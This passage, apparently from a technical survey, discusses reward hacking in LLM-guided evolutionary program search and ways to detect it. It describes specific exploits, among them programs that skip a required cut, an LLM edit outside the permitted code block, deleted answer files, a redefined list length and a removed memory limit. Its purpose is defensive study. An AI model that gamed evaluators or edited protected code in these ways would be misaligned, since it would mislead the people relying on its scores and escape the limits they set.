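The contract is looser for policies that keep or discard tokens in chunks, as FRC does with chunks of 20. These policies cannot always match the budget exactly, so the contract requires only that they keep at least one position, that the positions are valid and do not repeat, and that every prompt in a batch keeps the same number. A policy that kept every chunk would meet all these conditions. An upper limit would prevent this. With a budget of 491 tokens, for example, the evaluator could reject any policy that keeps more than 500, the budget rounded up to a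 whole chunk. The researchers propose a similar check for outputs that keep everything.

### An edit outside the permitted block

The second CacheCraft failure happened in a longer search of 1,500 iterations. OpenEvolve lets users put markers around the code that the language model may change, and this time the researchers had marked only the scoring formula. The function that returns the positions was outside the markers.

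At iteration 1,073, the best program used the same three signals as FRC, with different weights. It scored 90.70 at a compression ratio of 0.83, where FRC scores 91.2. This was encouraging because the search had started from a very different formula. But by iteration 1,264, a new program led with 95.61, about the same as no compression. An edit had removed the cut from the protected function, so the program again kept every token. The paper traces both failures to the same unchecked condition, so the evaluator evidently did not enforce the budget in this search either.

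The researchers had assumed that OpenEvolve enforced the markers, but version 0.5.1 did not. The language model describes each edit as a passage to find and its replacement. The code that applied these edits did not check whether the passage was inside the permitted block. The default prompt did not mention the markers either, so the only warning was a comment in the program. Earlier in the same search, another edit had cut a protected data structure from 22 fields to 5.

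The researchers discarded the program from iteration 1,264 and reported the one from iteration 1,073 as the result of the search. They had repaired and re-run the first two hacks, but did not do so with this one. They proposed a change of about ten lines that would make OpenEvolve reject edits outside the block, and a sentence in the prompt to tell the model about the rule. They also recommended a stronger reasoning model, which they expected to stay inside the block more often, but they reported no experiment that tests this.

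An analyser can find edits to the protected code by comparing it with the original file. Any difference is worth a warning, even if the score has not changed. It is safer to insert only the code between the markers into a clean copy of the file before each evaluation. Neither method would catch a missing cut in code that the candidate is allowed to edit, so the evaluator still needs to check the output.

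### Programs that interfere with the measurement

A candidate can also affect its score by changing something the evaluator relies on. In the GenProg case where a program deleted the correct answers, the answers were in text files, and the fitness function rewarded programs whose output was close to them. After several generations, many candidates with perfect scores suddenly appeared. The researchers inspected them by hand and found they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the test function gave a perfect score whenever the files were missing.

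After one candidate deleted the evaluator's files, it and all of its peers received perfect scores. Reading the code of most programs with false scores would therefore not have revealed a hack, and removing the program that deleted the files would not have corrected the other scores. The evaluator should treat a missing file as an error and restore its files before each run. If a candidate has already changed them, every score since then needs to be recalculated.

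Candidates can interfere without touching any files. One of the mathematicians interviewed by Bäuerle and colleagues said that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". AlphaEvolve's candidates in that study are written in Python, which lets a program define its own types of object and how their length is calculated. If the evaluator checks the length of such an object, the candidate's code determines the result. As with the special objects in the sorting example, making the evaluation function read-only does not prevent this.

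The same weakness could affect a check like CacheCraft's, which counts the positions a candidate returns. To make the count reliable, the evaluator can copy the positions into an ordinary list of its own and use that copy for both the length check and the score. Bäuerle and colleagues do not report what the redefined list did to the score or how the user found it.

*Let the Barbarians In* describes a candidate that disabled a memory limit. The task, called Prism, was to distribute language models across GPUs so that no GPU came under too much pressure. Pressure was defined as the request rate, weighted by how quickly the service must respond, divided by the memory left for the cache. The models placed on each GPU had to fit in its memory, so the program stored the memory limit in a variable.

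The language model rewrote the program and deleted this variable. When the program later tried to use the limit, Python raised an error, but the program caught it and carried on without the limit. Deleting the variable alone would have made the program crash, so the hack needed both changes, which a language model can make in one rewrite. Dharna and colleagues argue more generally that the abilities of modern models can "supercharge" older kinds of failure.

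The evaluator had relied on the candidate to enforce the memory limit. It could instead have kept the limit in its own code, added up the memory each placement required, and rejected any placement that did not fit. That check would work regardless of how the candidate produced the placement.

Another search in *Let the Barbarians In* tried to improve a team of language-model agents that write software together. The evaluator counted the failures in the team's work and gave a score of

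1 / (1 + number of failures).

Some of the failures it counted involved verification, the step in which an agent checks the team's work. When the researchers allowed the search to change the number and types of agents, the search removed the verification agent. Suppose a team has five failures, three of them in verification. Its score is 1/6, or 0.17. If the team stops verifying and nothing else changes, its score doubles to 0.33.

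On a separate set of programming tasks, the original team succeeded 40% of the time. Two earlier versions of the search, which could not change the set of agents, reached 47% and 53%, but the version without verification fell to 30%. This case is close to misspecification, because the rule rewarded having few failures even when the team had skipped the work in which failures could occur. But the researchers treat it as reward hacking and blame it partly on letting the search change too much of the system.

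### Limited edits and full rewrites

The deleted memory limit came from a search in which the language model could replace the whole program file. *Let the Barbarians In* reports that full rewrites made reward hacking harder to spot and significantly more frequent than limited edits to selected passages did.

Its other example is Cloudcast, a search for cheaper ways to send data from one cloud region to several others. The model was supposed to improve only the function that chooses the paths, but full rewrites let it also change the code that decided what to send. One program left out some of the data, which reduced the cost by 90%. The best legitimate solution cost 31.1% less than the simple method of sending everything separately to each destination. The evaluator would have rejected the program that omitted data if it had checked that every destination received all the data.

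The argument for limited edits is that the evaluator doesn't have to check code the model cannot change. If the memory limit is outside the editable block, no candidate can delete it. The researchers also suggest limiting the number of lines that may change, so that each program stays close to its parent. They compare this to reinforcement learning methods that penalise a policy for moving too far from its previous version.

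The evidence for the difference is fairly weak, because the researchers describe it as an observation and give no counts of hacks under the two settings. Their explanation is plausible, but it assumes that the search software confines edits to the block, and OpenEvolve 0.5.1 did not do so in the CacheCraft search. Limiting the number of changed lines would not have helped there either, because a small edit can completely change what a program does, and this mutation removed only a few characters from one line.

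Limiting edits to a permitted block also doesn't prevent hacks that the model can write inside that block. The GenProg candidate deleted the answer files when it ran, and a candidate confined to one function could do the same if the evaluator gave it access to those files. Running candidates in a separate process with no write access to the evaluator's files would prevent the deletion. A candidate could still exploit the evaluator by returning a new type of list, unless the evaluator copied the output before using it.

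Full rewrites are also useful, since some improvements require a different program structure. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends starting with limited edits and switching to full rewrites when the search needs more variety. The researchers advise first removing any code from the file that does not need to evolve. A search can also mix the two types of edit. Their configuration for ShinkaEvolve, another open-source system, chose a limited edit with probability 0.6, a full rewrite with probability 0.3, and a cross between programs with probability 0.1. If the system records which type of edit produced each candidate, an analyser can examine the full rewrites more closely, and the researchers could count how many hacks each type produces.

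The table lists the cases by the part that failed and marks those where the sources do not explain how the researchers noticed or fixed the problem.

| Case | Failed part | First visible sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft braking | Large forces rolled over to zero | Nearly perfect scores almost immediately | Not reported |
| Swimming creatures | Simulator added energy during fast movement | Unrealistic speeds | Simulator patched; details not reported |
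| Soft robots | Time step depended on the number of cells | Tiny robots vibrating across the ground | Larger minimum size, more damping, new time-step calculation |
| Carbon atoms | Energy model allowed atoms to overlap | All atoms at one point | Model patched, but the search found another fault |
| GenProg: empty list | Tests did not compare output with input | Not reported | Changed fitness function or banned behaviour |
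| GenProg: sleeping program | Limit covered only processor time | Not reported | Changed fitness function or banned behaviour |
| GenProg: deleted answers | Missing files earned a perfect score | Many perfect scores at once | Changed fitness function or banned behaviour |
| CacheCraft: 500-iteration searches | No check on the number of tokens kept | Score within 0.1 of no compression | Length check added, programs corrected and re-run |
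| CacheCraft: 1,500-iteration search | No length check, and edits could leave the block | Score about equal to no compression | Program discarded, boundary check proposed |
| AlphaEvolve: redefined list | Evaluator accepted the candidate's definition of length | Not reported | Not reported |
| Prism: memory limit | Candidate could delete the limit and catch the error | Not reported | Limited edits recommended |
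| Cloudcast: missing data | No check that all data arrived | Cost 90% lower | Limited edits recommended |
| Software team: no verification | Score counted failures in a step the candidate could remove | Lower success on separate tasks | Tighter control over editable parts recommended |

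## What scores and lineages reveal

Researchers noticed several of the hacks above because of an odd score, as when nearly perfect aircraft controllers appeared almost immediately. Scores and family trees take little effort to check because the search already records them. They can narrow thousands of candidates down to a few worth examining, though they cannot prove that a candidate is a hack. The check has to come early, because selection can fill a population with copies of a hack within a dozen generations.

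### How fast a hack spreads

In 1991, Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, calculated how quickly the best type of candidate takes over a population. In one of the schemes they studied, tournament selection, the computer fills each place in the next generation by drawing s candidates at random and copying the one with the highest score. Suppose a hack has the highest score and makes up a share p of the population. A place goes to another candidate only if all s draws miss the hack, which has a probability of (1 − p)^s. Each generation therefore raises the share of other candidates to the power s, and after t generations the hack's share is

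1 − (1 − p)^(s^t).

For one hack in a population of 1,000 and tournaments of two, p is 0.001 and s is 2. The hack's share is about 3% after 5 generations, 23% after 8, 64% after 10 and 98% after 12. Goldberg and Deb also estimate how many generations pass before all but one of n candidates are copies of the best:

(ln n + ln ln n) / ln s.

This gives about 13 generations for the same example, and about 4 with tournaments of eight.

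These formulas describe selection alone. They assume exact copies, fixed scores, and shares that match their expected values. In a real search, mutation breaks some copies of the hack, and chance matters a great deal while there is only one copy. For example, filling 1,000 places with tournaments of two takes 2,000 draws, and the probability that they all miss a single hack is 0.999^2000, or about 14%. OpenEvolve also adds programs one at a time instead of replacing a whole generation, and each child is an edited version of its parent. For such systems, the formulas give only a rough idea of how fast a hack spreads.

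Splitting a population into islands slows the spread of its best candidate. In *Growth Curves and Takeover Time in Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms* (2004), Alba and Luque put one best candidate into a population of eight islands with 512 candidates each. They used tournaments of two and connected the islands in a one-way ring, with eight candidates moving to the next island at each migration. The best candidate filled all the islands after 34 generations when migration happened every generation, and after 454 generations when it happened every 64.

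The candidate needed seven migrations to reach the last island, and seven waits of 64 generations account for 448 of the 454 generations. Its share of the population rose in steps because it filled each island quickly and then could not spread further until the next migration. At that interval, sending more migrants at a time hardly sped up the takeover, which took 457 generations with one migrant and 452 with 64.

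How many migrations a candidate needs to cross the network depends on how the islands connect. According to the survey *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), the network's diameter, the most steps needed to get from one island to another, is a good guide to how long information takes to spread. In OpenEvolve's five-island ring, the diameter is two if copies travel in both directions. A hack that stays at the top of its island could then reach all the others within two migrations, or 100 completed programs.

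A genuine improvement spreads in the same way as a hack, so a takeover is not evidence of hacking. But an analyser that examines each island's new leader before the next migration can stop a hack from spreading to other islands.

### Scores beyond a limit

Mathematics rules out some scores altogether. A common test problem asks for 26 circles that fit inside a square with sides of length 1 without overlapping, and the score is the sum of their radii. The circles cannot cover more area than the square has, so

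π(r₁² + r₂² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 1.

For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are the same size. Each radius would then be at most 1/√(26π), or about 0.111, and the sum at most √(26/π), or about 2.877. Packings always leave gaps between the circles, so the true maximum is lower.

When Ishibashi and colleagues ran searches on this problem without hack detection, some programs scored above 10^10, which fails the check. The team excluded any score above 3, a slightly looser limit than the check's.

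A limit check misses any false score below the limit. The best packing in these experiments scored 2.63599, against 2.6358 for AlphaEvolve and 2.6340 for the best human result. A program that falsely reported 2.70 would pass, although its lead over the 2.63599 record would be about 30 times the record's lead over the best human result. An analyser can therefore use the record as a second threshold. A score above it may be genuine, but it justifies a full check of the output, which for this problem means confirming that all 26 circles lie inside the square, that none of the 325 pairs overlap, and that the radii add up to the reported score.

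Rounding tolerance also matters when records are this close. If the evaluator lets circles overlap and extend past the edge of the square by up to δ, every radius can grow by δ/2, which raises the score by 13δ. A tolerance of 0.00001 can add about 0.00013 to the score, while the gap between AlphaEvolve's score and the best one is about 0.0002.

If the proof is right and applies to the problem, no valid candidate can exceed the limit by more than a rounding error. When a higher score is not the result of reward hacking, the usual reason is that the limit was proved for a slightly different problem. For example, the limit of 2.877 does not hold for circles in a rectangle with a larger area.

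Most tasks have no provable limit below a perfect score, so the analyser has to compare the score with what other methods achieve. In *Harmony Harness*, one candidate scored 100 on every measure for 30 programming tasks, so all its code worked and blocked every attack. The original scaffold had a combined score of 46.7 on the same tasks. Two existing scaffolds, graded identically on the same benchmark, produced secure, working code for 44% and 56% of tasks. The perfect score was an artefact, because the search had accepted candidates based on their performance on the tasks it was optimising for.

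A perfect score can also mean that the task was easy or that the search has solved it. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a mathematical search in which it was hard to tell which explanation was right. The researchers studied a procedure that simplifies the singular points of a geometric shape, which are the points where it is not smooth. They used AlphaEvolve to look for a ranking function, a quantity that must fall at each step and so shows that the procedure ends.

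In the first few runs, some candidates used information that changes with time, such as the number of exceptional divisors, which the procedure creates as it runs. A function that subtracts this number can fall at each step even if the shape is not getting simpler. The researchers also found that an apparently perfect score could come from a weak set of tests or a defect in the scoring.

### Sudden jumps

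A candidate that skips the hard part of a task often gains many points at once. In the longer CacheCraft search, the leading score rose by about five points between iterations 1,073 and 1,264, after an edit had removed the cut. However, *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* reports that the leading programs at those two iterations belonged to different lineages, so the rise does not measure what the edit gained. An analyser should compare each candidate with its own parent.

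Scores can also jump in searches without reward hacking. Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs in a dataset called EvoTrace, which contains 10,672 programs. The runs used four systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) and five language models on six mathematical problems and ten programming contest tasks. They describe the usual course of a run as "jackpot-then-flat", with most of the budget going to branches that contribute nothing to the final program. In one mathematical run, a single edit raised the score by 0.991 by introducing an optimisation method based on the software libraries JAX and Optax.

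Some huge score jumps come from how an evaluator records failures. One EvoTrace edit, which replaced a full sort with a faster partial one, raised the score by about 9.2 × 10^18. That is about the largest number a signed 64-bit integer can hold, so the parent's score was probably a placeholder for a failed run. Another edit gained 9,248 points just by moving a data type's definition earlier in the file. The parent had probably failed to compile because it used the type before defining it.

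An analyser should therefore set aside candidates whose parents failed, rank the remaining score gains within each run, and examine the largest first. This will miss a hack that raises the score a little at a time, such as a program that memorises one more of the evaluator's test cases with each edit.

### Sub-scores, run times and plateaus

Many evaluators record several measurements for each candidate. If these usually rise together, a candidate that improves on only one is worth inspecting. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. They typically began with a small run and worked out why the unoptimised measurements lagged behind the optimised ones before starting a larger run.

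The researchers did find unintentional reward hacking. Their evolved probes also improved on the starting program by less in the final tests than the search scores had suggested, but a gap like this can occur without any exploit. Two scores can also differ because of how they are calculated. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports an evolved program for recognising birds from sound recordings that ranked at 0.73 against human competitors on validation data and 0.89 on the final test. The final figure was the best of three, which may explain part of the difference.

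A very short run time can mean that a program has skipped some work. To recognise this, the designer needs to estimate the minimum time the task requires. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in the standard way takes about 1.4 × 10^11 arithmetic operations. A processor that performs at most 10^13 operations per second needs at least 14 milliseconds for this, so a program that finishes in 1 millisecond cannot have done the standard calculation.

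A matrix program that runs faster than the expected minimum time might still be legitimate if it uses a method that needs fewer operations or takes advantage of a special structure in the matrices. Large speedups can be legitimate too, as with the evolved load balancer from *Let the Barbarians In*, which was nearly 13 times as fast as the earlier version and balanced the work equally well. The minimum has to fit the method, and for many tasks nobody knows the fewest operations that any correct method needs. But every correct program must read the parts of the input that affect the answer, so the time this takes is a lower but safer limit.

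Hacks can also have low scores. Suppose each program must produce a file of predictions, and the task includes a sample file showing the required format. A program that submits a shuffled copy of the sample might earn a few points, while most real attempts crash and earn nothing. The search would then favour the copies, and the best score would level off early at a low value.

A search for unusually high scores would miss this hack. To find it, an analyser can compare the plateau with the scores of a few trivial programs, such as one that returns a constant or rearranges an example answer. If the scores match, the analyser should inspect the leading candidates.

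Runs without reward hacking also often plateau early. In EvoTrace, the typical programming-contest run found its best program about halfway through its budget. OpenEvolve levelled off at 2.502 on the circle-packing problem even after Ishibashi and colleagues increased its budget from 40 million to 146 million tokens. A run may plateau because the language model is too weak, the starting program doesn't lead to better ones, or the evaluator mistakenly rejects good programs.

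### Tracing a gain to its source

When a score looks suspicious, the lineage can show where the gain came from. The analyser lists the candidate's ancestors and their scores back to the starting program, finds the first ancestor whose score jumped, and compares its code with its parent's. This is usually manageable because lineages are short. In EvoTrace's 100-iteration runs, the median lineage from the starting program to the final one was six steps for mathematical problems and four for programming contests.

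The next step is to test which of the changed lines carry the gain. The analyser undoes each change separately and runs the evaluator again. Suppose a parent scores 40, its child scores 90, and the edit made three changes:

| Program | Score |
|---|---|
| Parent | 40 |
| Child with changes A, B and C | 90 |
| Child without A | 90 |
| Child without B | 41 |
| Child without C | 88 |

Almost all of the gain depends on B, so a person or a judge can focus on those lines. If the evaluator is noisy, the analyser has to run each version several times before trusting the difference between scores of 90 and 88.

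Changes can also work together. The memory-limit hack in the Prism task needed two changes, so undoing either would remove the gain. If two changes achieve the same thing independently, undoing one has no effect because the other still works. Adding each change to the parent on its own reveals this redundancy. For an edit with k changes, undoing each one and adding each one separately takes 2k evaluations in total, whereas testing every combination would take 2^k.

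Removing lines shows which ones caused the gain but not whether the gain is legitimate, because removing a good idea also lowers the score. Somebody still has to decide whether those lines contribute to the intended goal. This was easy in the two shorter CacheCraft searches, because the gain came from leaving out a cut that the task required.

The fault can begin before the first jump in score. One edit may remove a check without changing the score, and a later edit may exploit its absence. If the code changed at the jump looks harmless, the analyser should look further back for edits that removed checks or touched protected code. In the GenProg case of the deleted answer files, the order in which the evaluator ran the programs would have been more useful than their lineages.

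Code may also come from a program other than the recorded parent. In the OpenEvolve settings used by Ishibashi and colleagues, each prompt includes the three highest-scoring programs and two others chosen for variety. The language model can copy a trick from any of them, so a hack can appear in a program whose recorded ancestors never contained it. Tracing such copying requires saving the full prompts, as EvoTrace does.

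Lineages also help the designer decide what to keep after finding a hack. Discarding all of its descendants is cautious, but some may have lost the exploit or gained useful ideas. In CacheCraft, the program from iteration 1,073 was available as a fallback because its lineage had preserved the protected code by accident. But with only one such run, it was unclear whether the search would reliably find that kind of program or had been lucky.

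### Which edits raise scores

To study what evolution changes, Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits in EvoTrace into nine types. They developed the types by reading examples, then had a language model label the rest.

| Edit type | What changes | Example from EvoTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Numbers or settings only | Slightly different cooling rate in a search |
| Local refinement | Part of an existing routine | Bonus added to a scoring formula |
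| Architectural change | A core method | Trial-and-error search replaced by a formula |
| Composition | A new part joins the existing ones | Extra kind of move in a search |
| Efficiency | Same results at lower cost | Partial sort instead of a full sort |
| Bug fix | A hidden defect | Check for a failed calculation |
| Pruning | A part disappears | Final search phase deleted |
| Refactor | Organisation of the code, not its behaviour | Type definition moved |
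| External dependency | A library is added or removed | JAX and Optax imported |

To check the labels, one of the researchers classified 200 edits without seeing the model's answers. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. All the labels matched for 74.5% of the edits. The model failed in one category, external dependency.

Tuning was the most common type of edit, but external-dependency edits were most strongly linked to higher scores. Their odds ratio was 3.58, compared with 1.61 for efficiency edits and 1.55 for architectural changes. An odds ratio compares the odds that one type of edit raises the score with the odds for other edits. If other edits raised the score 20% of the time, a ratio of 3.58 would mean that external-dependency edits raised it about 47% of the time.

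The ratio of 3.58 is uncertain because it is based on 104 edits in the category that the model labelled unreliably. About two-thirds of all edits also had more than one label, so edits often introduced a new library and a new method together, as in the JAX example. The ratio does not separate their effects.

Adding a library is not in itself evidence of hacking. The library may provide a better optimiser, or it may give the program access to files or a ready-made solver that the designer wanted to exclude. An analyser can find most of these edits without a language model by comparing the import lines of parent and child, and can then check what the program uses the library for. Pruning that removes a check deserves similar attention, since a missing step caused the CacheCraft hacks.

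None of the nine edit types is a hack, and Pelleriti and colleagues do not report how many of the 10,672 programs were hacks. EvoTrace therefore cannot show how many hacks an analyser would catch by looking for certain types of edit. Its measurements mostly show how much of a run's progress was repetition or retuning. The exception is its re-scoring of some programs on private tests, which the next section covers.

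### Repetition, replay and retuning

Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines added during a typical run repeated lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. The share grew as the run went on in 118 of 121 cases, and the median gap between deletion and return was five iterations. According to their appendix, the figure includes lines that returned with different numbers, comments or spacing, so the share of exact repeats must be lower, although they describe the lines as byte-identical.

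Repetition wastes part of the budget but does not suggest hacking. The researchers expected it to increase just after a new best program appeared, but found no such pattern across 26 runs. Because deleted code often returns, an analyser can still use the same comparison to catch known hacks, by storing the lines that carried them and raising a warning if a later edit adds those lines again.

Pelleriti and colleagues tested whether gains depended on luck using EvoReplay, a software package they built to rerun parts of these searches. For each of 36 programs that they call breakthroughs, they gave a language model the original prompt ten more times. The typical result ran and passed the evaluator's checks but differed from the original program, with a median of 76% of the original score. The sample is somewhat mixed, since two of the four examples they describe in detail are labeled "neutral"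 and "regress".

Replaying the prompt that produced a program does not show whether its higher score is a genuine improvement or a hack. Either can recur because the prompt leads the model to it, as when the parent program already contains most of an exploit. Once an analyser has confirmed a hack, replaying the prompt can show how easily the model finds it. If the hack appears in eight of ten replays, the search will soon find it again even if the program is deleted.

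The last comparison is about how much of a gain comes from tuning constants. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a language model pick out the constants worth tuning, such as step sizes and numbers of restarts. They then tuned them with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the constants and uses it to choose the next values to try. After 24 evaluations per program, 22 programs had improved, 8 had not changed, and 6 had no tuned version as good as the original.

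For 15 of the programs, the researchers also compared the tuned score with the best score from the whole evolutionary run. Tuning matched or beat that score in 13 cases. One run worked on the Heilbronn triangle problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Evolution reached 0.521 in that run, while tuning the constants in an intermediate program reached 0.886. Even a large jump in score can therefore come from better constants in an ordinary program.

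The tuning gap is the run's best score minus the best score from tuning. If it is close to zero or negative, the later edits added little that tuning could not have provided. If it is large and positive, the gain probably needed new code, which gives the analyser a reason to trace the lineage and read the edits. A small gap does not show that a program is sound, because constants can overfit the evaluator's cases, and if the intermediate program already contains an exploit, tuning may make it more effective.

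## Testing candidates again under different conditions

A program with a sound method should still do well when the evaluation changes in ways that don't matter to the task. Many hacks depend on some detail of the evaluator, such as its test lists or the length of its time steps, and stop scoring well when that detail changes. An analyser can therefore score a candidate with both the evaluator that guided the search and a version that differs in a known way, then compare the scores.

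It helps to change one condition at a time. If a re-test combines new cases, a new random seed and a shorter time limit, a 20-point drop in score doesn't show which change caused it. The analyser can usually run several re-tests, because only candidates that take the lead or look suspicious need them.

### New cases, orders and seeds

The simplest re-test uses fresh cases of the same kind, which exposes programs like the lookup table in the sorting example. Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to validate the winning programs on held-out data after the experiment. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* also recommends out-of-sample validation within the evaluator for searches that tune machine-learning pipelines or agent scaffolds. But if that validation result counts towards the score, it is no longer an independent check, and the designer still needs a separate set of cases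 for the final check.

New cases help only if they change whatever the candidate relies on. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune in which agents had to learn, from reward and punishment, which objects were safe to eat. The researchers changed which objects were edible in every generation so that evolution could not build in the answers. Some of the best neural networks still had almost no connections and ignored most of their input. The evaluator always presented food and poison alternately, so these networks could alternate between eating and refusing by reversing their most recent reward. New objects presented in the same order would not have exposed this strategy. The researchers solved the problem by randomising the order, which makes alternating right only about half the time.

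Many evaluators use random numbers to generate their cases or starting positions, and a seed determines those numbers. Google Cloud recommends fixed seeds, which make scores repeatable and give every candidate the same conditions. But a long search under one seed can favour programs that happen to suit that seed's cases. To check for this, an analyser can run the winner under 20 new seeds. A program chosen without regard to its score would score higher under the original seed than under any of the 20 new ones about one time in 21. A search winner will do so more often, even if it solves the task legitimately, because the search chose it for its score under the original seed.

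### Running the same input twice

Google Cloud also suggests running the evolved function twice on the same input and checking that the outputs match, which catches programs that gain from randomness. For example, if 1,000 programs guess the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, the best will probably get at least 17 right. The chance that it gives the same 20 answers on a second run is about one in a million.

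The two runs should use separate processes, since a program could otherwise save its first answer and return it again. The check also rejects some legitimate programs. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, for example, a candidate may try random constructions and find a different good one each time. For such programs, the analyser can compare the scores of several runs instead of the outputs.

Repeating a test can also reveal noise in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable queries to cheap language models among the weaknesses that AlphaEvolve exploited. If an evaluator uses such a model to assess a candidate, repeating the query several times shows whether the score depended on one lucky answer.

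### Changing the input so that the answer changes predictably

When nobody knows the right answer to a new case, evaluators can still test a candidate if they know how the answer should change when the input does. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. For a sorting program, shuffling the input should leave the output unchanged, adding 7 to every number in the input should add 7 to every number in the output, and inserting another number should make the output one number longer.

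| Program | Shuffle the input | Add 7 to every number | Add another number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sort | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Always returns five zeros | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Always returns an empty list | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Returns its input unchanged | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Sorts from largest to smallest | Pass | Pass | Pass |

No single change exposes all the faulty programs, so the analyser needs several relations that fail for different reasons. It should also keep the original check that neighbouring numbers are in order, because the program that sorts in the wrong direction passes all of these tests.

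Physical simulations have similar relations. Moving a robot's starting point 10 metres along flat ground should not change its speed. If a candidate fails such a test, either it depends on something it shouldn't or the designer was wrong about the relation, perhaps because the ground was not flat everywhere.

### Finer steps and exact arithmetic

Shortening a simulator's time step reduces the energy that numerical errors add. In the earlier spring example, going from 100 to 200 steps per second cuts the fast spring's energy growth in one second from 2.7-fold to 1.65-fold. A creature that gets its speed from this error will slow down as the steps get shorter, while one that really swims should keep about the same speed.

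Mathematical evaluators have the same weakness when they calculate an area from a limited number of points. In the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve had to propose a function, and the score compared how much the function overlapped with shifted copies of itself to the square of its total area. A proof shows that this score cannot exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve always settled on a highly irregular function that exploited the evaluator's numerical integration and got an impossibly high score.

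Georgiev and colleagues do not describe the functions in detail, but a simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose an evaluator samples a function at points 0.001 apart. A triangular spike 10,000 high and 0.0001 wide has an area of 0.5, but the evaluator misses it if it lies between two sample points. When the area is in the score's denominator, missing the spike can make the score too high.

If the researchers tried the problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. The evaluator could then calculate the area exactly. The overlap between a step function and its shifted copy changes linearly between whole-step shifts. If the range of shifts begins and ends on a whole step, the minimum overlap must therefore occur at a whole-step shift, so the evaluator would need to check only those.

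For another problem, the candidates were polynomials, and the evaluator looked for their largest and smallest absolute values on a circle by sampling it at many points. The researchers kept the sampling coarse enough for fast evaluation and checked the results on a finer mesh after the search. A finer mesh could still miss a peak, but a theorem by Bernstein limits how quickly a polynomial can change. If n is the polynomial's degree and K is the number of evenly spaced points, the true maximum is at most

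(largest sampled value) / (1 − πn/K),

as long as K is greater than πn. For a polynomial of degree 100 and 10,000 points, the true maximum can be at most about 3.2% higher than the sampled one.

Rounding can also make an evaluator give the wrong score. Standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic calculates (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ as 0, not 1. In one problem that Georgiev and colleagues studied, the score was the position of a function's last change of sign, and smaller was better, so an evaluator that missed a late change would give too good a score. They tried a fast floating-point evaluator, which they call "leaky", and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. For a related problem on sphere packing, they had to use extended precision and exact fractions in the evaluator itself. Where exact arithmetic is too slow for every candidate, a search can score them all with the fast evaluator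 and check each new best candidate with the exact one.

### How much a tolerance is worth

Many evaluators accept small constraint violations because rounding would otherwise disqualify good candidates. The search can exploit this tolerance. In the circle-packing problem, a tolerance of δ adds 13δ to the score, as calculated earlier. A tolerance of 0.000001 per constraint would therefore add 0.000013, enough to change the last digit of the 2.63599 record.

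The circles can gain slightly more by also moving outwards, since growing in place uses only half the allowance at the walls. To find the limit, shrink every radius in an accepted packing by δ/2. The circles then no longer overlap, and they fit into a square with sides of 1 + δ. If S is the highest possible score without any tolerance, the accepted score can be at most

(1 + δ)S + 13δ.

With S near 2.636 and a tolerance of 0.000001, the greatest possible gain is about 0.0000156.

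The same calculation gives a way to repair the packing. Shrinking the radii by δ/2 and then scaling the whole arrangement down by a factor of 1 + δ gives a packing that needs no tolerance, and its score is the one to report. A computer can confirm this without rounding, because two circles with centres (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) do not overlap if

(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)²,

and both sides are exact fractions when the coordinates and radii are.

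An evaluator error as small as 0.000013 would matter because some reported improvements are even smaller. On a problem Erdős posed about the overlap of two functions, Georgiev and colleagues improved the best known bound from about 0.380927 to 0.380924, a difference of 0.000003. Another of their improvements appeared only in the eighth decimal place.

The researchers could verify some results more fully than others. AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. The evaluator added up the overlaps, and once the total was below about 10⁻²⁰, the researchers could use simple mathematical results to prove that an exact arrangement existed nearby. In another problem, on sets of points that represent a whole sphere, they accepted any set with an error below 10⁻⁸. They call these sets high-precision candidates for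 a solution and leave a computer-assisted proof to future work.

A tolerance can also make a test harder to pass. In a task about stacking blocks over the edge of a table, the evaluator rejected a stack unless its centre of mass was behind the edge by more than the tolerance. AlphaEvolve's program left a margin of twice the tolerance, so its stack fell slightly short of the theoretical best, but rounding could not explain its stability at the edge.

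### Hacking or luck

Some honest winners do worse on a re-test just because they were lucky the first time. Suppose each score is a candidate's true quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If 1,000 honest candidates have the same true quality and independent noise, the top score will on average exceed that quality by about 3.2σ. The figure is 2.5σ for 100 candidates and 3.9σ for 10,000.

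For example, suppose every candidate solves half of all possible cases, and the evaluator draws 100 new cases for each one. The standard deviation of their scores is 5 percentage points, so the best of 1,000 candidates will score about 66% and fall back to about 50% on a re-test. With 10,000 cases per candidate, the standard deviation is 0.5 points, and the best will score about 51.6%.

In a real population, candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If true quality is also normally distributed, with standard deviation τ, the expected drop for the best of 1,000 is

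3.2σ² / √(σ² + τ²).

When τ equals σ, this is about 2.3σ. Evolved programs are also related to each other and often run on the same cases, so their errors tend to coincide, which leaves fewer independent chances for a lucky score.

When the evaluator is noisy, rerunning a winner with the same evaluator, as well as with a changed one, can separate luck from dependence on the evaluator's details. Suppose a winner scored 90 in the search, then averages 84 over several more runs with the same evaluator and 52 with an evaluator that has a shorter time step. The 6 points lost in the first set of reruns were probably luck, because only the noise changed. The other 32 points depend on the time step.

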